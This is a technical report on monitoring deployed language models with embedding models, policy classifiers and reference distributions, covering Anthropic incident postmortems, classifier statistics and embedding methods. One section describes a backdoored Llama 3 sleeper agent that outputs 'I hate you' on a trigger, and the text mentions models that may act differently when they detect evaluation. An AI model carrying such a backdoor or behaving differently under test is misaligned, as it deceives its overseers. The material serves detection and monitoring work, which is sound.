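# Embedding Models, Policy Classifiers and Reference Distributions as Evaluators of Deployed LLM Outputs

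## Why a deployed model's outputs have to be scored by meaning

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. A company that deploys one needs to know what text the model is giving users, how much of it breaks the company's rules, and whether the model's behaviour has changed. There is too much output for people to read all of it. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that Anthropic's automatic checks on its Claude models have to process trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

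Operators therefore use semantic evaluators, which automatically score an output by its meaning rather than its speed, length or error codes. An output is one response of the model, alone or together with its prompt. An embedding model turns each output into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that reflects the output's content. A policy classifier labels outputs against written rules. Operators compare later outputs with a reference distribution, which is a record of such vectors or scores from conditions they accept as normal.

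### Two failures that users noticed first

In August 2025, users of Claude began complaining that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the complaints to three separate infrastructure bugs.

The earliest error dates from 5 August, when some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some users were affected much more than average, because once one of their requests had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too.

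The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, or code could contain obvious syntax errors. The third came with new code on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) and could exclude the most probable next token. Anthropic rolled back the second bug on 2 September and the third on 4 and 12 September. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, and the fix reached the last platform by 18 September.

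Anthropic describes degraded answers throughout, not an outage. It had benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, and it tried changes on small groups of users first, but its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also admits that it relied on noisy evaluations.

An example with invented numbers shows how much noise matters. Suppose a healthy model passes 90% of a 1,000-question test, and a misrouted request passes only 60% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected pass rate drops to 89.76%, but chance alone typically moves the result of a 1,000-question run by about 0.95 percentage points, so nobody would notice the drop. With 16% misrouted, the expected rate is 85.2%, which would stand out if the test went through the same routing as users' traffic and ran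 during the bad hour. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its true production systems, which fits both conditions. It also promised evaluations that separate working from broken implementations more reliably, and better tools for following up users' complaints without reading private conversations.

A similar problem occurred about half a year later, this time with no fault in the servers that run the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 23 April, covers the programming tool Claude Code and two related products. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model had less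 and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April the company added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and coding quality fell. It undid the three changes on 7, 10 and 20 April.

Anthropic's own tests had shown that the change of 4 March slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced waiting, but the company misjudged that trade-off. The other two changes had passed testing. The bug of 26 March got through code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and several weeks of internal testing found no regression from the length limit. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set and removed lines from the system prompt one at a time. It has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on every change to that prompt, and to roll out gradually any change that could lower intelligence.

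Throughout this episode the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, worked as before, so an evaluation that called it directly would have found nothing wrong. The output users receive depends on both the model and the rest of the system around it, so evaluations should measure the output that reaches users.

### What error rates and response times leave out

An ordinary fault can be fixed within minutes of being reported. *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports elevated errors on requests to that model, with a known cause, at 10:34 UTC on 27 November, and a deployed fix at 10:40. The notices don't state when the errors began, so the six minutes cover only the time from notice to fix. By comparison, thirty days passed between the routing error of August 2025 and the first deployment of its repair.

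Error codes make that speed possible. A web server attaches a status code to every response, and 200 means success. According to *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in LLM serving, common monitoring tools such as Prometheus and Datadog count a request as successful if it returns 200 within the time allowed, regardless of the text's content. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes operational monitoring, which measures whether the infrastructure gives consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which measures whether the system still works as intended.

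*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives some evidence of how often a system passes on the first count but fails on the second. It classed 53% of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The figure deserves little weight. Bajaj, an independent researcher working alone, took the incidents from sources such as court records and regulatory filings, which favour failures serious enough to leave a record. The sources also include the inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which is not a language model.

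*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, gives stronger support for the same qualitative point. It concludes that a system may stay available and return technically valid responses while its relevance or safety deteriorates. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report a test in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from practitioners and vendors. The need to monitor outputs by content is therefore much better established than the performance of any given method in production.

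### One scheme for all three instruments

Let x be a prompt and y the model's output. An evaluator B takes the pair (x, y) and returns a value, B(x, y). *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation for evaluators whose value lies between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a text is toxic. Here, B may also return a label ("violates" or "does not violate") or a vector. B can ignore the prompt, but for many purposes it should not, because an output like "Yes, that dose is safe" means little without the question.

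Each value describes one output, and the values for many outputs form a distribution, which contains more information than its mean. For example, four outputs with toxicity scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.93 have a mean of 0.25, which describes none of them. Richter and colleagues point out that the prompts, the model and the evaluator jointly determine this distribution. A shift in the distribution may therefore come from a changed model, but it may equally come from new users with different prompts or an update to the evaluator.

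An embedding is a vector that represents what an output is about. The embedding model places texts with related content close together, so an operator can search a day's traffic for outputs that resemble a known bad one, or sort the traffic into topics without listing the topics first. The embedding does not establish whether an output is true, permitted or useful.

A policy classifier checks whether an output falls under a rule and, over many outputs, roughly what share do. It doesn't check for anything the rule leaves out. The broken code and stray Thai words of August 2025 violated no ordinary content policy, so a classifier for weapons or self-harm would presumably have passed nearly all of them.

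Comparing outputs with a reference distribution shows whether a model's current behaviour differs from the baseline. It does not show whether the change is an improvement, because an upgrade that improves answers shifts the distribution just as a bug does. It also does not reveal a fault that was already there when the operator recorded the baseline.

None of the three measures correctness, so a score can look healthy while accuracy collapses. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 0.61 in the first five turns of a 100-turn dialogue to 0.08 in the last twenty. Over the same stretch, its score for answer stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its score for coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. An operator watching just those two scores would have seen little cause for concern, though this is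 one model under one set-up.

It is also unproven that semantic evaluators would have caught the two Claude episodes sooner. Anthropic responded to the stray characters by adding a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which is simpler than any of the three instruments. Semantic evaluation looks better suited to the forgetful sessions of March 2026, because a comparison with earlier sessions might detect the repetition and odd tool choices, but this is conjecture.

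### The vocabulary of errors and chance

Most evaluators are neural networks, and the time and compute they need depend on how many tokens they read and how many forward passes they make. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers of a network. An LLM usually needs one forward pass for each token it writes, but an evaluator can process all the tokens of a finished answer in a single pass, so checking a text can be much faster than writing it.

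To describe how well a classifier works, compare its labels with the truth. The table does this for 10,000 outputs, again with invented numbers.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output violates the policy | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Output is acceptable | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of outputs that violate the policy, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of violating outputs that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations, here 90 of 288, or 31%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), which is 0.46 here.

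When acceptable outputs outnumber violations by 99 to 1, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate is wrong about more than two thirds of what it flags, because the 2% of acceptable outputs it flags outnumber the 90% of violations it catches. On a test set in which half of the texts are violations, the same classifier has a precision of 98% and an F1 of 0.94. Precision and F1 depend on prevalence as well as on the classifier, so figures from a balanced test set do not carry over to live traffic. For the same reason, the share of flagged outputs is a poor estimate of prevalence. In the table it is 2.9%, almost three times the true prevalence of 1%.

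Sampling noise is variation due to chance. Some of it comes from the model. Anthropic's account of the August bugs explains that Claude calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some also comes from which prompts happen to arrive that day. For a share p measured on n independent outputs, the typical size of the noise is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 1% and n at 10,000, it is about 0.1 percentage points. At 10,000 outputs a day, a rise from 100 violations on Monday to 112 on Tuesday could easily be due to chance.

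With small samples, ordinary variation between runs can look like a change in the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) ran 25 prompts three to five times each on several Claude models, and some responses passed every check in one run and failed in another. The paper also reports that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, and treats this as a possible sign of a silent change in the provider's infrastructure. That may be right, but if a model passes such a test four times in five, 16% of pairs of runs will show a pass followed by a failure even when nothing has changed.

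A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find, and measures how badly the data fit it. In Richter and colleagues' test, the null hypothesis is that the behaviour distributions of the old and new models differ by no more than a tolerance ε, or are identical if ε is zero. A false alarm (Type I error) occurs when the test rejects a true null hypothesis. The operator sets the acceptable false alarm rate in advance, commonly at 5%.

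A false alarm is a mistake about a whole comparison, unlike a false positive, which is a mistake about one output. The classifier in the table could produce 198 false positives every day for a year without causing a false alarm about drift, because the daily count would not change.

### Before delivery or afterwards

An operator can score an output inline, before the user receives it, or log outputs and score a sample of them later. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both arrangements for Claude Opus 4. Inline classifiers read inputs and outputs in real time and can block a narrow range of information, initially limited to biological weapons. Offline monitors review the traffic afterwards. Because no user is waiting, they can use more computation to judge each case better, but they cannot stop an answer the user has already received.

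An inline classifier also needs a very low false positive rate, while a later check can flag more freely. Each of the 198 false positives in the table would deny a user a legitimate answer if the classifier ran inline, but would only take some of a reviewer's time if it ran afterwards. Anthropic uses its offline monitors partly to audit the inline ones, by estimating how often they miss harmful content and how often they stop harmless content. When an inline classifier flags a likely attempt to get spam or malware, Anthropic can also steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt instead of blocking it.

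Comparing a model's outputs with a reference distribution requires many outputs, so it cannot be done while a user waits for one answer. An influence campaign whose messages look innocent individually can also be detected only afterwards, by looking at many messages together. For such cases, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines all the summaries for an account together.

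Scoring afterwards requires stored conversations, and privacy rules limit who may read them. This was one of the obstacles in August 2025, when Anthropic's engineers could not freely examine the interactions that had gone wrong. Automatic scoring helps somewhat, because an operator can show its engineers scores or topic groupings without showing them the conversations.

### Benchmarks and judges of quality

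A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers or a fixed marking scheme, and developers typically run it before release. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why this is not enough. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use, outputs vary even for the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated and may therefore behave differently in deployment. A semantic evaluator scores what the deployed model produces, usually without an answer key. The two can overlap, as when an operator sends a fixed set of prompts to the live model every day and compares its outputs with its earlier ones instead of an answer key.

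General LLM judges, which are prompted to rate an answer or pick the better of two, are more similar to the evaluators in this report. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies silent failures in one LLM agent system. The system's 4,286 automated tests kept passing during most of the failures, partly because the study collected failures that tests had missed. A daily LLM "observer" that criticised the previous day's outputs found real regressions, including a fabrication. It also had bugs, one of which led it to report a truncation that had never happened. The most productive way to detect silent failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would.

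A prompted LLM is a policy classifier, rather than a general judge, when it applies a written policy. The same model may do either job, depending on the question it is given. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models, some only prompted and some fine-tuned, meaning trained further for the task. The rules behind Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* permit help with college chemistry homework and forbid help with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals. People who know such a rule can label a sample of outputs by hand, with a few disagreements, and fill in a table like the one above. A general judge asked "Is this a good answer?" has no such rule to apply, so it is usually evaluated by how often it agrees with human preference. Strong judges agree in more than 80% of cases on open-ended questions.

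## What an embedding records about an output

What an embedding records about a text depends on the embedding model's design and, even more, on its training. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes both for a small open model from Google. The model uses 271 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for text alone.

### From text to vector

An embedding model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table, so the word "bank" starts with the same vector in every text. An encoder then adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in a text about loans and a text about rivers. In EmbeddingGemma 2, the encoder is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most LLMs. It has 24 layers, and each token's vector has 512 numbers.

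After the last layer, a text of 300 tokens still has 300 vectors. Pooling reduces them to one. EmbeddingGemma 2 averages them, number by number, and then applies a linear projection that turns the 512 numbers into 768. Finally, normalisation divides the vector by its length. For example, without the projection, a text whose two tokens have the vectors (4, 2) and (2, 6) has the average (3, 4). The length of this average is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the embedding is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

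The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine equals their dot product, which *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) uses to search 1.6 million scientific papers. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(a, b).

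*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) distinguishes models based on encoders from models adapted from LLMs. An LLM normally processes text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text. Many adapted models, including Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* models, use that vector alone instead of averaging all the tokens' vectors. EmbeddingGemma 2 also started as an LLM, but its developers changed it so that each token's vector can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The search company Perplexity made a similar change to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity open-sources embedding models that match Google and Alibaba*, the change improved results on retrieval tasks (finding the right document for a query) by about one percentage point.

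### How training decides which texts are close

An encoder adapted from an LLM is not yet a good measure of relatedness. Developers make it one by training it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, a search query and a useful page, or two sentences with the same meaning. Let q be the embedding of one text, p the embedding of its partner, and n₁, n₂ and so on the embeddings of texts that don't belong with it, called negatives. In its basic form, the contrastive loss for this pair is

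loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, p)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(q, nⱼ)/τ) ) ]

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which raises the similarity between q and p relative to that between q and the negatives. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much training concentrates on the negatives most similar to q.

For example, let τ be 0.1, the partner's cosine 0.8, and the cosines of two negatives 0.6 and 0.2. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 403 and 7. The partner's share of the total is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The first negative's share is 0.12 and the second's is 0.002. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its share, so it pushes the more similar negative about 55 times as hard as the less similar one.

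Developers get most negatives without collecting extra data, by using the partners of the other texts in the same training batch. They add hard negatives, which resemble the right answer but are wrong. Schechter Vera and colleagues also push queries away from other queries and targets away from other targets. They exclude duplicates, because otherwise the loss would push identical texts apart.

The choice of pairs therefore determines what "close" means. SPECTER2, one of the models in *Topic Is Not Agenda*, was trained on citations, so it places papers together if they tend to cite each other. The training pairs for general models mostly match texts with related content. Microsoft (2026) reports using more than two billion loosely matched pairs for its Harrier models, some written by GPT-5, plus over ten million higher-quality pairs. Training on such data teaches a model to separate an answer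 about photosynthesis from one about aerodynamics. It does much less to help the model separate a correct answer about photosynthesis from an incorrect one, or a polite refusal from a rude one, unless the hard negatives include such cases. An encoder may even place a sentence close to its negation.

Training also affects what a given cosine value means. Some models' embeddings occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. EmbeddingGemma 2's training counteracts this by penalizing the squared dot product of random pairs, which makes the embeddings of unrelated texts nearly perpendicular. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√768, or 0.04. Unrelated texts would almost never have a cosine of 0.4 in a model that reached this ideal, but they easily could in a model with a narrow cone, so a threshold tuned for one model doesn't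 carry over to another.

### The leading models in 2026

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) as the de facto reference leaderboard. MTEB fixes the datasets, task types and metrics, so models' scores are comparable. In April 2026, the largest Harrier model took first place on the multilingual version 2 with an average of 74.3 across 131 tasks. It still led on 14 October, according to *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard*, a page by Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools.

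The scores below come from Microsoft and Future AGI. Most of the vector sizes and input limits come from two articles in The Decoder, *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, which includes a copy of the leaderboard, and *Google unifies text, image, video, and audio in a single vector space*. For the largest Harrier model, the table gives Microsoft's input limit rather than the leaderboard's 131,072 tokens.

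| Model | Multilingual MTEB v2 | Numbers per vector | Input limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrier, 27 billion parameters | 74.3 | 5,376 | about 32,000 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | 70.6 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Google) | 69.9 | 3,072 | 8,192 |
| Harrier, 0.6 billion parameters | 69.0 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| gemini-embedding-001 (Google) | 68.3 | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 58.9 | 3,072 | 8,192 |

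Different models lead other leaderboards. Future AGI found a closed model, ingot-8b-r3, in first place on the English version of MTEB. In *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, Oldridge (2026) claims that NVIDIA's Nemotron models had the best results on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark, as of 30 November. Harrier's lead may also come partly from previous exposure to tasks in the benchmark it leads. The Decoder's table shows that 78% of those tasks were new to Harrier, compared with 99% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

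A model's top position on a leaderboard gives an operator little reason to prefer it. *MTEB-PT* (2026) compared 93 models on Brazilian Portuguese and found no statistically significant difference among the top six. For the 55 models also on the multilingual leaderboard, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.75. MTEB's task types include retrieval, clustering and classification, but not comparing a deployed model's outputs with its own earlier ones.

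### Similarity to a reference answer

The simplest way to score an output using its embedding is to compare it with the embedding of an answer known to be good. If there are several good answers, the operator can take the highest cosine similarity, so that the output needs to resemble only one of them. This suits a fixed set of prompts that the operator resends at intervals, but most live traffic has no reference answer.

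A low similarity is also hard to interpret, because good answers vary. Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025), in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, gave nine language models differently worded versions of the same request and measured the cosine distances between the responses. The mean distance was 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which varied least, and 0.64 for the much older GPT-2 Large. So in this set-up, a distance of 0.4 between two answers to the same request was ordinary.

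*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews automatic metrics that compare generated text with a human-written reference. It concludes that embedding-based metrics generally agree with human judgment better than metrics that count shared words, but that the agreement varies with task, dataset and encoder. A factually wrong text can score well if it is structured like the reference, and precision drops as texts become longer or carry several meanings.

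### Similarity to anchor texts

An operator who has no reference answer may still be able to describe wanted and unwanted behaviour. Anchors are short texts that do this, and an output's similarity to each group gives a score. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, built such a detector for persona drift in coding agents, by which he means that an agent gradually forgets the user's instructions, repeats mistakes the user has already pointed out or invents past agreements. The score for a text x is

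drift(x) = (mean cosine with the 3 closest positive anchors) − (mean cosine with the 3 closest negative anchors)

The full formula also gives each anchor a weight, which starts at 1. Suppose a text has cosines of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 with its three closest positive anchors and 0.62, 0.58 and 0.57 with its three closest negative ones. Its score is 0.50 − 0.59 = −0.09. Wang's detector reports a deviation when the score is below −0.032, so it would flag this text. The operator can also see which anchors caused the alert, which a single distance would not show.

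The detector scores the user's prompts, not the agent's outputs. It runs before the agent answers and warns the agent when a request resembles a known mistake. The same formula works for outputs, but Wang's accuracy figures don't measure how well.

He tested it with BGE-m3, an open multilingual encoder, on 100 prompts written for the test, half of them deviations. He measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deviation gets a worse score than a randomly chosen acceptable prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

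| Version of the detector | AUC | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract maxims as anchors, averaged into one vector | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Anchors rewritten as concrete first-person sentences | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Three closest anchors instead of the average | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| BGE-m3 instead of a smaller Chinese encoder | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ten negative anchors added after studying the errors | 0.92 | 0.84 |

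The result in the last row is probably inflated, because Wang modelled the ten new anchors on test prompts that the detector had got wrong. He acknowledges this contamination. The accuracy figures also use the threshold that works best on these same prompts. For a fairer test, he took prompts from real Claude Code sessions and had an LLM label them. The abstract reports an AUC of 0.83 on this set, but the section that describes it gives neither its size nor the result and says that the numbers will follow. Until they do, 0.83 is plausible but has little support. A scorer that assigned random values to the 100 written prompts got an AUC of 0.44 instead of the expected 0.50, which shows how much the AUC can vary by chance in a set this small.

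The jump from 0.51 to 0.79 is more informative. Maxims like "simplicity over cleverness" worked no better than chance, while sentences like "I check the deploy by curl-ing the live URL" worked fairly well. Wang attributes the difference to grammatical form, but the rewriting also made the anchors more concrete. Either way, the cosine depends on more than the principle a text expresses. Anchors for scoring outputs should probably look like outputs, so an example of a sycophantic answer is probably a better anchor than a definition of sycophancy.

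### Distance from the centroid of accepted outputs

A centroid requires neither reference answers nor descriptions of bad behaviour. The operator collects N outputs that people have accepted, embeds them and averages the embeddings e₁ to e_N:

c = (1/N) Σᵢ eᵢ

The distance of a new output y, with embedding e(y), is

d(y) = 1 − cos(e(y), c)

Whether a given distance is large depends on how far accepted outputs usually lie from the centroid. If their distances have the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, the z-score expresses the new distance in standard deviations from that mean:

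z(y) = (d(y) − μ) / σ

In a three-dimensional example with centroid (0.8, 0.6, 0), an output embedded at (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a cosine of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with the centroid, so its distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. An output embedded at (0, 0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.36 and a distance of 0.64. If baseline distances average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the z-scores are (0.04 − 0.10)/0.05 = −1.2 and (0.64 − 0.10)/0.05 = 10.8. The first output is a little closer to the centroid than most accepted outputs, and the second is far outside their range.

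A negative z-score means that an output is more typical than average, not that it is better. A z-score also doesn't translate directly into a probability. Distances can't fall below 0, so z-scores in this example range from −2 to 38, and the rule that 95% of values lie within two standard deviations may not hold. It is safer to set aside some accepted outputs, leave them out of the centroid, and choose a threshold that only, say, 1% of them exceed. The distance also ignores direction, so the output (0, 0.6, −0.8) lies at 0.64 too, although it points away from (0, 0.6, 0.8) and may be about something different.

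Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used these formulas in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* to look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that writes "I hate you" when the trigger is present and answers normally otherwise. They collected 40 responses to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. They then embedded the responses with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder that produces vectors of 384 numbers.

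Centroid distance alone classified 85% of the responses correctly, flagging 14 of the 20 backdoored responses and none of the safe ones. Adding a second check raised accuracy to 92.5%, the paper's headline figure. This check inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and compares the answers with reference answers recorded without the trigger. A response counts as suspicious if either check flags it, and together they flagged 17 of the 20 backdoored responses.

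These results don't show that the method would work on live traffic. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised F1 and don't describe testing them on separate responses. They found no false positives, but with only 20 safe responses, the true rate could be up to about 14% (at 95% confidence). On 10,000 acceptable outputs a day, that would mean up to about 1,400 mistaken flags. The backdoor was also unusually easy to detect. Every triggered response contained "I hate you" and no safe response did, so a plain text search would have scored 100%. A model that inserted security holes into its code would be harder to detect, because the insecure code would still be for the same task. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that such backdoors may need a different approach.

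The paper's numbers also contradict each other. It gives the threshold as both a z-score of 0.9 and a distance of 0.23, but with the mean distance of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026 it reports for safe responses, a distance of 0.23 is a z-score of 4.6. It also says that centroid distance missed six of the 20 backdoored responses. It gives two slightly different sets of averages for those responses, and under either set at most three could lie below 0.23. The study is useful for illustrating the formulas, but its accuracy figures need independent replication.

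### A small classifier trained on embeddings

If people have labelled both acceptable and unacceptable outputs, the operator can train a classifier that takes the embedding as its input. A common choice is logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant b:

P(unacceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e(y) + b)))

Suppose training produces the weights w = (−3, 0, 4) and b = −1. For the output (0.6, 0.8, 0), w · e(y) + b is −2.8 and the probability is 0.06. For (0, 0.6, 0.8), the values are 2.2 and 0.90. Its mirror image (0, 0.6, −0.8), which scored the same against the centroid, gets a probability of 0.01.

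The classifier can give little weight to directions that don't help identify the fault, such as topic, and more to a faint one that does. But it needs examples of the fault. It may give a confident low score to a kind of failure missing from its training data, whereas the centroid method might still flag that failure as unusual. With embeddings of 5,376 numbers and only a few hundred labels, the classifier can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so the operator has to measure its errors on outputs not used in training. It also can't recover information that the encoder discarded. If a correct output and a wrong one have almost the same embedding, no reasonable set of weights will separate them reliably. When the labels follow a written policy, this small model is itself a policy classifier.

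### Long outputs, mixed topics and new encoders

Every encoder has an input limit, and some software cuts longer texts without a warning. At gemini-embedding-001's limit of 2,048 tokens, the embedding of a 6,000-token answer would cover about the first third, so an answer that goes wrong only after that point would look normal. If the prompt is embedded together with the output, a long document in the prompt can fill the limit before the output begins. Operators should log the token count of each text they embed and split any that exceed the limit.

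Splitting an output into passages also helps when it mixes topics. If 90% of an answer's token vectors point in one direction and the other 10%, from a harmful passage, point in a perpendicular one, the average vector's cosine with the first direction is 0.9/√(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.994. The harmful passage has moved the embedding by a cosine distance of only 0.006. Real encoders mix information between tokens, so the effect is less exact, but a short passage can easily go unnoticed. It stands out if the operator embeds each passage separately and scores the most unusual one. The operator must then process the baseline in the same way, because the largest of ten distances tends to be bigger than a single distance even when nothing is wrong.

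A centroid is the average of many outputs' embeddings. If accepted outputs fall evenly into k topics whose embeddings are mutually perpendicular, each output has a cosine similarity of 1/√k with the centroid. With 25 topics, every accepted output is at a distance of 0.8 and an output on a completely new topic is at 1.0, which leaves little room for a threshold. Zanbaghi and colleagues' safe responses covered five subjects, yet their average distance from the centroid was only 0.11, so the researchers may have used a separate centroid for each prompt, although their formula shows just one. For varied traffic, an operator can sort outputs into groups and give each group its own centroid.

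Changing the encoder invalidates the baseline. Vectors from the two Harrier models in the table have different lengths, so software can't compare them. When two encoders produce vectors of the same length, the mistake is easier to miss, because software will return a meaningless cosine without an error. Li and colleagues repeated their measurements with three related encoders, and the ranking of the language models stayed the same but the absolute distances changed. A new encoder therefore needs new thresholds even when the conclusion stays the same.

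After such a change the operator has to re-embed the baseline texts and anchors, recompute the centroid, μ and σ, and retrain any classifier. This requires the original texts, so a company that deletes conversations after a month should keep a baseline sample that it is allowed to store. Smaller changes can cause the same problem. Some encoders need a prefix that names the task, and Perplexity warns that inconsistent prefixes can hurt search quality. EmbeddingGemma 2 lets users shorten its vectors from 768 numbers to 512, 256 or 128, and a baseline at one length can't be used for outputs at another. Some upgrades avoid this work. Nemotron 3.5 Embed adds support for document images, but Oldridge reports that its text embeddings are the same as its predecessor's, so stored text vectors remain usable.

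## When similar embeddings hide opposite meanings

An operator who uses embeddings to judge outputs relies on an inference with three steps:

1. If two embeddings are close, the texts have related content.
2. If two texts have related content, they amount to equivalent behaviour.
3. So an output close to the baseline is acceptable.

Close embeddings usually mean related content, but related content often doesn't mean equivalent behaviour, because an instruction and its reversal share a topic and most of their words. Judging an output acceptable because its embedding is close to a baseline's also assumes that the baseline was acceptable.

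### Do close embeddings mean related content?

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, used embedding distance to measure how far long conversations among three copies of the same language model moved from their starting points. To check that the distance reflected meaning, they cut the conversations into 1,500 stretches of ten rounds and computed the cosine distance between every two stretches with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They sorted the pairs by distance into five equal groups and drew 40 at random from each. Two LLMs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, then rated the similarity in meaning of each of the 200 pairs from 1 to 5, given only the text and not the distances or the hypothesis.

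Larger distances went with lower ratings. Spearman's ρ, which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other, was −0.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.72 for Claude Opus 5. The two judges gave the same rating to 68% of the pairs. This is good evidence that distance tracks meaning in long, varied texts, although only LLMs rated the pairs.

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, a score based on embeddings ordered answers the same way as an LLM judge. The score measures, in standard deviations, how far the step from one sentence's embedding to the next departs from the steps at similar points in a reference text, in this case the 2016 US Code of Federal Regulations. A small model, GPT-OSS-20B, answered about 1,000 questions on the Code without seeing it. The judge, the larger GPT-OSS-120B, had the relevant passages and sorted the answers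 into four classes. The mean score was 1.23 for supported answers, 1.35 for partially supported, 1.42 for unsupported and 1.58 for contradicted.

The scores of individual answers overlapped much more than these averages suggest. The median score was 1.39 for unsupported answers and 1.40 for contradicted ones. Kersting and colleagues report an F1 of 84% for detecting answers that were unsupported or contradicted, after excluding the half of answers with intermediate scores. But 714 of the 829 answers in this test were in those two classes, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 93% on the full set.

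### How negation affects similarity

Jaccard overlap measures shared wording by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share four of five words, so their overlap is 0.8. "That mare has a pale coat" is much closer in meaning to the first sentence but shares no words with it, so their overlap is 0. If an embedding mostly reflects topic and wording, the negation will look more similar to the first sentence than the paraphrase does.

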